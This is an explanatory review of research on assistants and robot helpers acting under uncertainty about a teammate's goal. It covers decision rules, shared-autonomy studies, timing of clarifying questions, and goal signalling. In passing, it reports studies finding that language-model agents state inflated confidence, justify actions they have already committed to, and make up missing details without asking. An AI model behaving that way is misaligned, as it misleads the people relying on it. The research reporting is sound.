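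Both tests used recorded behavior, so the models' actions couldn't affect what the people or programs did next. The tests therefore can't detect overconfidence caused by the system's own help.

More reasoning doesn't always prevent these errors. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that offer help without being asked, includes a case in which a user has several browser tabs open, including one about Google Gemini. The user needs no help, and a model that answers immediately gets this right. When the model reasons step by step, it guesses that the user may be doing research, then that the user may need assistance, and finally that the user wants to look up information. At each step, the model treats its previous guess as an observation. This single example doesn't show how often reasoning has this effect.

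*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that language-model agents reported confidence consistently higher than their success rate with all three methods it tested. It attributes this to agents' tendency to justify an action they have already committed to instead of criticizing it. The scores were still useful for ranking, since higher confidence tended to go with success. But an agent that needs actual probabilities, for example to decide whether heating the stock is worth the risk, would first have to correct the scores against its past results.

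## Choosing help while the task is uncertain

A newcomer often has to choose a job before it knows the task. Suppose it has time for only one job before the guests arrive. It can start the soup, start the salad, or lay out bowls, which the guests will need for either dish. The table gives the team's payoff in points.

| Newcomer's job | Task is soup | Task is salad |
|---|---|---|
| Start the soup | 10 | −10 |
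| Start the salad | −10 | 10 |
| Lay out bowls | 6 | 6 |

If the newcomer is 70% sure the task is soup, and that estimate is accurate, starting the soup earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Starting the salad loses 4 on average. Laying out bowls earns 6, so it is the best choice here, even though it isn't the best job for either dish. More generally, if the newcomer believes the task is soup with probability p, starting the soup earns 20p − 10 on average, which beats laying out bowls only if p is above 80%.

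The next table shows what several decision rules earn on average when the newcomer's belief is correct.

| Rule | 50% sure of soup | 70% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the likeliest task | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Mix the single-task policies by belief | 0 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Do nothing until 90% sure | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Maximize expected value | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimize the largest possible regret | 6 | 6 | 6 |
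| Do what helps with every task | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A newcomer that mixes policies by belief, as ATPO and RecBayes do, never chooses the bowls, because each policy assumes the dish is known and starts it. If the newcomer believes the dish is soup with 70% probability, it starts the soup 70% of the time, for an average of 4, and the salad 30% of the time, for an average of −4, which gives 1.6 overall. As long as the belief is correct, mixing can't beat the better of the two policies, because its payoff is an average of theirs. Randomizing can be worthwhile for an agent that sees its payoffs, since it may learn from trying the less likely task, but these newcomers see no payoffs.

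### What overconfidence costs

Maximizing expected value does at least as well as every other rule in the table, but it depends on the belief being accurate. A newcomer that is 95% confident when it should be 70% confident starts the soup. It expects 9 points but gets 4 on average, 2 fewer than it would have earned with the bowls.

Underconfidence can also reduce what a newcomer earns. A newcomer that is 70% confident when it should be 95% confident lays out bowls and earns 6, when starting the soup would have earned 9. In this kitchen, an error in the belief only matters if it changes which job looks best. A newcomer that is 78% confident when it should be 60% confident still lays out bowls and loses nothing.

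The 80% threshold depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for starting the soup on a salad day were 30 points instead of 10, the newcomer should start it only when more than 90% confident that it is a soup day. A fixed confidence threshold, like the one in Fu and colleagues' robot arm, can therefore be too high for some kinds of help and too low for others.

### Averaging over the possible goals

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined the hidden-goal MDP for choices like these. It is a POMDP in which the assistant sees everything except the other agent's goal, which stays the same throughout an episode. The two agents take turns, and the assistant can pass.

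Even this restricted problem is hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that working out how well an assistant can do is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even when every action has a predictable effect. The proof uses agents whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goals until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues expect real people to be more informative, so they use a shortcut. For each goal g, they calculate the value Q_g of every action as if the assistant knew the goal. The assistant then takes the action with the highest average value:

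value of action *a* = Σ b(g) × Q_g(*a*)

Researchers call this QMDP or hindsight optimization. It finds the bowls because it averages the values of actions before choosing one, whereas the mixture rule averages policies whose actions are already chosen. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses essentially the same approximation, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals and policies it has inferred.

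The weakness is in Q_g, which includes the assistant's future reward calculated as if it will know the goal from the next step onwards.

### Waiting for evidence that never comes

Suppose the newcomer can also wait, losing 1 point per round. Under hindsight optimization, it plans as if it will know the dish after one round and then earn 10 points, so it values waiting at 9. That is more than the 6 points for the bowls, so the newcomer waits, and it keeps waiting until it is more than 95% sure of one dish.

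Waiting may make sense if the cook is about to do something informative. With the earlier likelihoods of 88% and 27%, a trip to the onions would raise the newcomer's belief in soup from 70% to 88%, and a trip to the lettuce would lower it to 28%. The newcomer would start the soup in the first case and lay out bowls in the second, for an average of 7.2, or 6.2 after subtracting 1 for the delay. This is slightly better than laying out bowls now.

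But if the cook will chop tomatoes whatever the dish is, the belief stays at 70%. The calculation still gives another round of waiting a value of 9, so the newcomer waits again and loses a point every round until the guests arrive.

The same assumption leaves out the value of learning. If the newcomer will know the dish after any action, an action that would reveal it has no advantage over one that wouldn't. The newcomer would therefore never ask the cook a question if asking had even a small downside.

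Fern and colleagues saw a milder case of excessive waiting in a kitchen game. Twelve graduate students each prepared dishes from eight recipes, while an assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, and mix or heat them. One version of the assistant used hindsight optimization and tended to wait until one goal was much more likely than the rest. Another calculated each action's value as if the assistant would help only once and the person would then finish alone. This second version helped sooner and saved people 64% of their actions on average, compared with 54% for hindsight optimization. Hindsight optimization probably waited longer because it assumes the assistant can help again later, so it calculates little loss from doing nothing now.

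Planning further ahead could in principle fix both problems, but it made little difference in these experiments. In a game where the assistant opened doors for a player, searching three steps ahead raised the saving in simulations from 54% to 62%, but each decision took more than 80 times as long. In the kitchen, it made no clear difference. These results are limited evidence about the value of gathering information, because neither assistant could ask questions and the simulations gave the search an exact model of the simulated person.

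Training can also produce excessive caution, as it did for the Minecraft assistant that learned to build almost nothing.

### Helping before the goal is clear

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied the expected-value rule to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. If all the objects are ahead of the hand, moving forward helps with any of them, so the robot can do it without knowing which one the person wants. If the hand is exactly between two equally likely objects, the movements toward each would cancel out, so the robot does nothing.

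The person's joystick commands constantly give the robot information, though the robot never tries to gather any. The robot infers the goal only from these commands, not from how the arm moves. The arm's movement includes the robot's own help, so treating it as evidence would make the robot more confident in whatever it already believed.

Ten people used hindsight optimization and a predict-then-act method to pick up objects from a table. The predict-then-act robot helped with a single predicted goal, and only once the hand was fairly close to an object. People were significantly faster with hindsight optimization and used the joysticks less. But they felt less in control and tended to prefer the predict-then-act robot, although this preference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

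In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) then tested a harder task, in which people used a robot arm to spear one of three pieces of food with a fork. Of the 23 people recruited, 22 completed enough of the study to be included. The difficult part was pointing the fork downwards, which is necessary whichever piece the person wants and so plays the same role as the bowls.

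The predict-then-act robot gave no help 69% of the time. It took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start helping, while people using hindsight optimization finished the whole task in an average of 18.5 seconds. Compared with using the joystick alone, predict-then-act produced no statistically significant improvement in speed or success. Hindsight optimization improved both, and this time people preferred it to predict-then-act.

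This study also found that expected-value help can fail even when the robot isn't confused about the goal. Sometimes the robot slightly misjudged where the food was. When people tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept moving it back to the wrong place, because every option it was averaging over contained the same mistake.

A third experiment is closer to ad hoc teamwork because the person and the robot worked separately. The person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and they had to avoid working on the same box at once. The analysis included 26 people. The predict-then-act robot committed to a box once it was 50% sure which one the person was going for, and then stopped watching. With hindsight optimization, the robot kept adjusting and never came within eight centimetres of the person's hand, the distance that counted as a collision. The predict-then-act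 robot was that close 0.44% of the time.

Yet the whole job took 65.9 seconds with hindsight optimization, compared with 60.6 for predict-then-act and 58.6 for a robot that stamped the boxes in a fixed order and ignored the person. Javdani and colleagues attribute the extra time to slower movement, since the other two robots used a better motion planner. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule, but it shows that a team can lose more time to careful adjustment than it saves by avoiding conflicts.

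### Preparing for the worst

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and a newcomer may not trust its own estimates. It can instead use minimax regret, which doesn't require them. An action's regret under a task is how much lower its value is than that of the best action for that task. Starting the soup has a regret of 0 if the task is soup and 20 if it is salad, while laying out bowls has a regret of 4 either way. Under minimax regret, the newcomer chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is laying out bowls.

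This protects the newcomer against overconfidence, because its level of confidence doesn't affect the choice. But even when good evidence makes it 99% sure of soup, the newcomer still lays out bowls and gives up an average of 3.8 points.

Minimax regret is also sensitive to unlikely tasks on the list. Suppose the newcomer adds a picnic. On a picnic day, packing a basket would earn 10 points, starting either dish would lose 10 and laying out bowls would lose 15. On a soup or salad day, packing the basket would lose 10. The largest regret is now 25 for laying out bowls and 20 for every other job. If the newcomer has to choose one job outright, laying out bowls now ranks last under minimax regret, even if the chance of a picnic is one in a thousand.

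Fern and colleagues obtained much stronger guarantees for cases where unwanted help does no harm. In their helper-action model, the assistant offers one action at a time, such as opening a door. It earns a point if the agent accepts, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring the offer. If the assistant always offers the action that suits the most remaining goals, each ignored offer rules out at least half of them. With eight possible goals, the assistant can be wrong at most three times, and with 226 at most seven, whichever goal is the real one.

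An assistant can sometimes guarantee even fewer mistakes, depending on how the paths to the goals divide. If there are eight destinations and the remaining ones split evenly at every junction, the assistant may have to be wrong three times. If the destinations branch off a main road one by one, an assistant that always offers to continue along the road will be wrong at most once, because leaving the road reveals the destination.

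These results assume that the agent ignores an offer only when it doesn't suit the goal. They also don't apply to the payoff table, where starting the wrong dish loses 10 points. When wrong help carries no penalty, the assistant has no reason to hold back. In the door-opening game, which fits this model, the assistant never chose to do nothing.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant can also help without inferring the goal. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes assistance via empowerment, in which the assistant tries to give the other agent the ability to reach as many goals as possible. In a kitchen, this might mean clearing the counter or not blocking the stove.

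A newcomer that only does steps common to all the possible goals can't be misled by a wrong inference about the task, but it doesn't use its teammates' actions to work out the goal. For example, it will keep laying out bowls even after the cook has put the stock on, which suggests what the dish is. It also can't help much when the goals have few steps in common.

Puig and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in a household simulator. At each step, their program picked goals at random, predicted a plan for each and helped with the subgoal that came up most often. The program did little to speed up people's tasks. This is only weak evidence about empowerment, because counting common subgoals is a rough substitute for measuring how many goals someone can reach.

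### Looking for steps that several goals share

Puig and colleagues' helper combines goal inference with this search for useful common steps. A neural network generates 20 possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next if they had each goal. The helper drops a goal if the person does something that isn't in the plan predicted for it. The network generates new goals when none are left or after 15 steps.

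The helper then scores each possible subgoal, such as getting a plate onto the table:

score = p × (steps saved) − (helper's steps) − 5 × (extra disorder)

Here p is the share of the guesses that include the subgoal, and the steps saved are how much sooner the helper could reach it than the person would. Extra disorder is how much further reaching the subgoal would move things from where they started.

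For example, suppose the helper can fetch any of three items in 10 steps, while the person would need 40, so fetching a needed item saves 30 steps. Ignoring disorder, bowls that appear in every guess score 30 − 10 = 20. A stockpot in 70% of the guesses scores 0.7 × 30 − 10 = 11. A lettuce in 30% of them isn't worth fetching, because it scores 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1. Because the program compares steps as well as finished goals, it can choose the bowls without a special rule for caution.

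When the helper knew that a person needed plates but not which table they were for, it handed the person the plates. When it found that an object it had picked up was unnecessary, it put the object back. Removing the disorder term led the helper to make 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home but had only a small effect on speed.

In 100 simulated test episodes, this helper sped up tasks more than every alternative that didn't know the goal, including one that acted only on the likeliest goal. Using several guesses helped most when the network had little training data and its guesses were less accurate. Ten people then did 40 trials, either alone or with one of three helpers, and the helpers ranked in the same order as in simulation.

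The formula penalizes helping with the wrong thing only for wasted steps and disorder. That is reasonable for plates, which the helper can put back, but it would underestimate the harm of putting dressing on ingredients meant for soup.

### Keeping several guesses alive

*MindZero* uses this household planner but replaces the goal guesser with a language model. For each moment in a recording, the model lists several goals g_i and gives each a probability q_i. Its reward during training is

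Σ q_i × ln(P(actions | g_i) × P(g_i)) − Σ q_i × ln q_i

The first sum is high when the model gives most of its probability to goals that are plausible and explain what the person did. In the household tests, a larger language model estimates how plausible each goal is and how well it explains the person's actions. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the probabilities in the model's list of goals. It is highest when the probability is spread evenly and zero when a single goal has all of it.

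The entropy term rewards the model for spreading probability across goals. Suppose soup and salad start out equally likely, and the cook makes one trip to the onions, which has a likelihood of 88% if the goal is soup and 27% if it is salad. Without the entropy term, the model gets the highest reward by putting 100% on soup, because any probability on salad lowers the average. With the term, it gets the highest reward by putting 77% on soup, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives. This works only if the goals on the list are different. If the model listed soup twice, at 50% each, it would be rewarded for uncertainty that it didn't have.

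Training needs no labels of what people wanted. Once trained, the model gives its guesses and their probabilities directly, without calling the larger model or a planner to check them.

In the paper's general description, the assistant mixes single-goal policies, weighting each by how likely it believes that goal to be. This is the rule that earns 1.6 in the kitchen. The experiments used better rules. The household helper used Puig and colleagues' subgoal scores, and the helper in a simpler gridworld favored actions whose value was high when averaged across the model's guesses.

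The table shows household results for different sources of goal guesses. Speedup is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus 1, so a 19.1% speedup means the task takes about 16% less time. Qwen3-4B is a small open-weight model.

| Source of the goal guesses | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goals | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
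| Qwen3-4B, full training | 19.1% |
| Without the estimate of which goals are plausible | 17.0% |
| With only one hypothesis | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy term | 5.2% |

Helping towards random goals was slightly worse than not helping. Committing to one hypothesis lost almost half the benefit of the full method, and removing the entropy term lost almost three-quarters. The larger loss is surprising, because a model that is overconfident in one hypothesis should do about as well as a model limited to one. The test had only 16 episodes, each run three times, and the paper gives no margins of error for these variants, so the order of the two may be due to chance. According to the main text, the training and test apartments were different, but the appendix lists one apartment in both sets.

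### When the guesses keep changing

In the gridworld, a simulated person brought two of eight colored objects together, and a helper could carry one of them. Training raised the speedup to 23.0% for one small model and 24.5% for another. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, run without extended reasoning so that they could respond in real time, gave a speedup of 0.0%. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and didn't pick anything up before the task ended.

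Each of those steps may have looked best under the helper's latest belief. But when that belief keeps changing, a newcomer that maximizes expected value one step at a time can walk towards the stove, then the lettuce, then the stove again, and help with neither dish. Mixing policies can cause the same back-and-forth even when the belief is steady. A newcomer could avoid some of this by sticking with a job for a few steps unless the new evidence is strong, though the experiment didn't test that.

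The comparison also favored the trained models, because only their instructions said that the person always picks up the nearer object first. The zeros therefore illustrate well the effect unstable guesses can have, but they are weak evidence about how well larger models could help with the same instructions or with time to reason.

*MindZero* also reports a study in which 12 people did four household tasks through a computer interface. The table gives the average number of steps.

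| Task | Alone | Qwen3-4B before training | Qwen3-4B after training | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| B | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| C | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| D | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |

Before training, the small model slowed people down on two of the four tasks, and its average speedup was 2.6%. After training, it sped people up on all four, by an average of 19.7%, compared with 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini-3-Flash wasn't statistically significant, but the reported standard errors match the spread across the four tasks, so the test probably had very little power to detect a difference. The improvement from training is more convincing because it appeared on every task.

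### Knowing when to stay out of the way

In all these experiments, the person was busy with a task that the helper could speed up. A newcomer may also have to recognize when there is nothing useful to do. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated homes, where a robot should act only if a person's false belief or unstated goal is holding them up. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing about this until he looks for the apple and can't find it, and should then fetch it from the refrigerator.

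This is harder than waiting until the robot's confidence reaches a threshold. The robot might be sure that David is mistaken long before the mistake matters, and correcting him then would interrupt him for no benefit. In the payoff table, his belief about the apple affects the value of helping only once he needs the apple.

Zhang and colleagues compared models that respond directly to each new observation with a system that first decides whether to update its memory, reason about the person, act or do nothing. The system keeps a record of where things are and a separate record of where each person thinks those things are. It intervened correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with at most about 12% for any of the direct models. Its task accuracy was 14.4%, while the direct models scored below 4%.

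## Asking, probing and informative actions

The cook knows which dish the guests ordered, so a newcomer can ask instead of waiting for evidence. If it can't talk to the cook, it can arrange the work so that the cook's next step reveals more about the dish. Sometimes the cook will also be trying to make the dish obvious. But a question interrupts the cook, arranging the work this way can slow it down, and a newcomer that treats actions as messages will sometimes see a message where the cook didn't intend one.

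### What a question is worth

In the earlier kitchen example, starting the right dish earns the team 10 points, starting the wrong one loses 10, and laying out bowls earns 6 whatever the dish. Without asking, a newcomer that is 70% sure the dish is soup does best to lay out bowls. If it asks and the cook answers truthfully, it will start the right dish and earn 10, which is 4 more than laying out bowls. If interrupting the cook loses the team 1 point, asking is still better by 3.

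This difference is called the value of information. For a question with possible answers r,

value = Σ P(r) × (best expected payoff after hearing r) − (best expected payoff now)

The value of an answer depends on what the newcomer could do without it. If there were no bowls to lay out, the newcomer would start the soup for an average of 4 points, and the answer would be worth 6 points. If it were already 95% sure of soup, it would earn 9 points by starting it, so the answer would be worth only 1 point and would barely make up for the interruption. With the bowls available, an answer is never worth more than 4 points, so the newcomer should never ask if interrupting the cook loses 5 points.

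A question has no value if every answer leads to the same action, even when the agent is unsure of the task. If two salads both need washed lettuce next, a newcomer that can't tell which one the cook is making learns nothing useful by asking. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that clarification matters most when the plausible readings of a request would lead to substantially different commitments or actions. They offer this as design advice, without data, but it follows from the formula. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns the idea into a benchmark called Ask2Decide, in which an agent plans from incomplete records and can question someone who holds the missing facts. The value of each fact is the regret that can arise if the agent never learns it, and the benchmark includes control cases in which the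 fact leaves the plan unchanged.

The calculation also assumed a correct answer. If the cook mishears and answers wrongly 10% of the time, the value of the question falls from 4 points to about 2, because the newcomer can no longer fully trust "soup" and should still lay out bowls after hearing "salad". The wording of the question therefore matters. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that hard questions can lead to wrong or uncertain replies, and then to more questions. Their robot chooses what to ask about, such as an object's color or shape, by weighing how much the answer would narrow the options against how easily a person can give it.

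### The best moment to ask

A question is also wasted if the teammate was about to reveal the answer anyway. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Mirsky, Macke and colleagues (2021) work out when an ad hoc agent called the fetcher should ask. A worker walks to one of several workstations, each of which needs a different tool, and the fetcher has to bring the right tool there from a toolbox. The fetcher can ask where the worker is going, but asking uses up a step for both of them.

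In the paper's example, the worker's routes to stations 1 and 2 can look the same for up to nine steps. The fetcher needs six steps to reach the toolbox, whichever tool it will pick up. The best time to ask is step 6. Before then, the fetcher's actions don't depend on the answer, and the worker's route may still reveal its destination. A fetcher that asks later may have to wait at the toolbox, and after step 9 the route has already revealed the destination. Asking about station 3 is never worthwhile, because the route to it separates from the other two within five steps.

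Mirsky and colleagues then tested the timing rule on 100 random grids with 400 stations each. The fetcher could ask only whether the destination was in a particular half of the remaining stations, and could keep asking until it was sure. When it started asking at the toolbox, it took an average of 3.65 more steps than a fetcher that knew the destination from the start. The best method without the timing rule took 7.25 more. Each question took a step, so the fetcher must have asked fewer than four on average. Narrowing 400 stations to one by questions alone would take eight or nine, so it got the rest of the information by watching its teammate.

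The saving is small compared with the whole job, which took 65 steps with perfect knowledge. It also depends on allowing only yes-or-no questions. The researchers left "What is your goal?" out of this test because it would always have taken exactly one step. A fetcher that can ask that question has little need to time its questions carefully.

Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, extended the method to choose which question to ask. The first version planned for the worst case, which may be rare, where the worker's route stays ambiguous for as long as possible. In one position on the 2021 paper's grid, the worker could hide which of two goals it was heading for until its fifth step, but a worker choosing at random among the shortest routes would reveal it after two or three steps on average. The new fetcher uses these averages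 to estimate how many steps each possible question would save, and asks the best one only if the saving exceeds the penalty for asking.

In these tests, each question carried a penalty of half a step, plus a further penalty for every station it named. When naming stations carried no penalty, the new method did about as well as simpler rules. Its lead grew as the penalty rose, and at half a step per station it asked 23% fewer questions. The new method needs several hours of computation to prepare for each grid and then about nine seconds per run, compared with less than a quarter of a second for the simpler rules.

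In both studies, the worker always answers truthfully and takes a shortest route. The 2021 fetcher drops a station from its list if the worker takes a step that isn't on a shortest route to it, so a single detour could remove the true destination.

### Do language models ask in time?

An agent that works with people through text can usually ask whatever it likes. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing matters. They removed a piece of information from a task, then inserted it as a message after a fixed share of the run. The models couldn't ask for it. The table shows the results for MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that take 6 to 20 actions with software tools. Each figure is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

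| Missing information | Given at start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Which data to use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In a run this short, the 10% mark is the first or second action, so an agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce has to find out almost at once. By 30%, about three-quarters of the benefit is gone. The fetcher could wait because its first six steps were the same for every station, but these agents start building the wrong thing straight away. In both cases, the time to ask is just before the first action that depends on the answer.

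The abstract makes the stronger claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The results support this for information about missing data sources given 90% of the way through a run, but late information about the goal made no difference. In software repair tasks, information about constraints still helped at that point, raising the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68. The samples were small, with 5 to 28 task-model combinations for each kind of information on MCP-Atlas.

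Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose whether to ask questions in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but every task was missing information, so asking in about half the sessions may not have been too much. Asking so late is the clearer problem, at least when the missing information was the goal.

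These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may time their questions better. According to the review in *AgentAbstain* (2026), ClarifyMT-Bench also found that ten language models all asked too little, and that this got worse as conversations grew longer. Noisy-ToolBench found that agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

One remedy is to have the agent explicitly weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user, as a language-model agent does in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility when questions demanded a lot of effort. It also doesn't require tuning a new threshold for each setting.

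### Moving to get a better view

When talking isn't possible, the newcomer can act to get better evidence of its teammates' goal, which is called active goal recognition. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) gave an early formulation in which the observer also has its own work to do, and found that the best behavior balances that work with recognizing the goal.

In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang and colleagues study an observer whose only task is to infer an actor's goal. In their opening example, the observer can place one monitor to help determine which of two goals the actor is heading for. A monitor on the way to only one goal is informative whether or not it goes off, but one on the way to both is useless, however likely the actor is to pass it.

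Their observer moves around a grid and sees only a small area in front of it. At each step, it does the following:

1. Look, and update its beliefs about the actor's goal and position together, much as ATPO does. If it saw nobody, combinations that put the actor in plain view drop out.
2. Simulate possible moves and what each might reveal, several steps ahead, and score each resulting belief.
3. Make the move with the best average score, and repeat.

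The score is mainly the sum of the squared goal probabilities. A belief of 50% in each of two goals gives a sum of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while a belief of 90% in one and 10% in the other gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The sum is the expected probability that the observer assigns to the true goal, so maximizing it favors moves that will identify that goal.

The table shows how often the observer assigned more than 50% probability to the true one of three goals when the actor arrived. The columns give the observer's starting distance from the actor, on a grid of 20 by 20 squares.

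| Observer | 3 squares | 5 squares | 10 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| Searches for the actor, then follows it | 54% | 24% | 16% |
| Heads for the actor's likeliest position | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Simulates ahead, as above | 86% | 60% | 30% |

Both belief-based observers did far better than the one that searched and followed. From five squares away, they identified the goal 60% and 70% of the time, compared with 24%. But at the two longer distances, the observer that simply headed for the actor's most likely position did better than the one that used simulation. The simulation looked only about four steps ahead on this grid, so it often ended before the observer would have seen the actor.

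Some of the gain came from the inference method rather than from movement. The two weaker observers also used an older method that ignored the times they saw nobody. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same observations, the newer one still did better. Time spent looking would also count against an ad hoc agent, but this experiment doesn't include it.

### Steering the teammate to a revealing choice

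Zhang and colleagues' observer sees more but does not affect what the actor does. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that helps with the work in a way that makes the person's next choice reveal more about their goal. The robot looks for critical decision points, where people with different goals would act differently next.

In the cooking version, a person and a robot take turns to make one of 30 meals. The robot simulates its possible actions and the person's likely responses, then scores the resulting situations. It favors actions that fit many of the recipes, because these do little harm if its guess about the meal is wrong. It also favors situations in which the person's next step would differ most between recipes. It takes the first action towards the highest-scoring situation, observes the person's response, updates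 its belief about the meal and plans again.

In one example, a person is making either a salad or a stew, which share most of their ingredients. The robot doesn't know which dish it is, so it fetches the kale, the last of the shared ingredients, rather than guess by putting something in the bowl or the pan. The person then has to add the kale to one of them, which reveals the dish.

The same method works with tomatoes. Suppose there are tomatoes left to chop, and the cook chops them 80% of the time whatever the dish. The newcomer learns nothing about the dish from seeing this. The other 20% of the time, the cook goes to the onions with probability 88% for soup and 27% for salad, and otherwise to the lettuce. If the newcomer chops the last tomatoes itself, the cook has to choose between onions and lettuce. The newcomer's belief in soup then rises from 50% to 77% if the cook chooses onions,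 or falls to 14% if the cook chooses lettuce. The tomatoes needed chopping anyway, so getting the extra evidence takes no extra work.

A probe must leave the teammate's choice of task open, though. Heating stock would be a bad probe because the cook may switch to soup just to avoid wasting the stock.

The paper reports that, in simulation and on real robots, its method made earlier and more accurate inferences than the baselines. One baseline, Bayesian Delegation, doesn't steer the person, and another only maximizes information and, according to the paper, takes many wrong actions. The method needs the full list of recipes. To predict recipes quickly, it uses a network that picked the right one in 84% of held-out action sequences, a result the researchers attribute to the overlap between recipes.

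### Teammates who want to be understood

An action is legible if it lets an observer work out the goal quickly. Sometimes an agent can act legibly without being less efficient. If its destination is up and to the left, for example, going left first can show an observer sooner where it is going without lengthening the route. In other cases the agent has to give up some reward to be legible, as in the office-supplies game, where the human made one item of each kind to show that both mattered.

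A person chooses a pedagogic action partly for what the helper will conclude from it. A pragmatic helper interprets the action with that purpose in mind, while a literal helper assumes that the person acts as if alone. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study assistance games in which whether the person can get what they want depends on which of these ways the robot helper reasons. "Corrigible" means that the person can correct the robot's course.

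Their example is a block-building task. One block already stands on another. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

The literal robot uses inverse optimal control, which is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. It starts out 20% sure of the wide shape. A person who wants the wide shape has only one good move, a block at the side. A person working alone on the tall shape could start with either block, so even a perfectly rational one would begin at the side half the time. If b is the robot's starting belief in the wide shape, then after seeing a block at the side it believes in that shape with probability

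b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b at 20%, this is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top, which completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and put its block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape can't get it with either first move.

This limit, the inference ceiling, arises whenever the best actions for one goal are also among the best actions for another. Noise doesn't cause it, and assuming a more rational person doesn't raise it. In this example, the literal robot builds the wrong shape whenever its starting belief in the wide shape is below a third.

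### How one block can settle the goal

A pedagogic person chooses a block by thinking about how the literal robot would respond, allowing for its occasional mistakes. The table gives the person's expected points, calculated from the paper's formulas with b at 20% and the robot's rationality parameter at 1.

| Person's block | Wants the wide shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
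| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to place the first block on top, because the robot will then be sure what to do and will probably do it. After a block at the side, the robot is less sure and more likely to make a mistake. The two goals therefore no longer share a best move. A pragmatic robot that expects this reasoning concludes from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape, and it is certain of this if the person is perfectly rational. It adds its own block at the side, and the team earns the full 2 points.

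Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if it meets two conditions:

- Every goal has at least one best signalling action, and no goal shares its best signalling actions with another.
- Signalling costs nothing, so the team can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the beginning.

In such games, this single round of reasoning about each other provably gives an optimal strategy for the whole game, however long it is. Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has, which is far less than solving a general assistance game takes. If the game fails the check, the method returns no strategy.

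However, the signal depends on a small difference, which exists in the block example only because the person imagines that the robot might make a mistake. If the literal robot never made mistakes, someone who wanted the tall shape would earn 2 points from either block, and the block at the side would be ambiguous again. Real people are also imprecise. A block at the side should raise the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape from 20% to only 31% if the person's rationality parameter is 1, and to 71% if it is 5.

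### If nobody is signalling

All this assumes that the person is thinking about what the robot will infer, and strangers may not be. The worker in the tool-fetching studies plans without considering the fetcher, and some members of an ad hoc team may not know they are on one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac check their theory by calculation on the block example, which can't show how often real people signal.

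The paper's payoffs show the harm done when the robot misreads the person's action. Suppose again that the wide shape is right 20% of the time, and that the person is perfectly rational but acts as if working alone. If they want the tall shape, they start at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot takes this as a definite signal for the wide shape and ruins the build.

| Average points | Person signals | Person works as if alone |
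|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |

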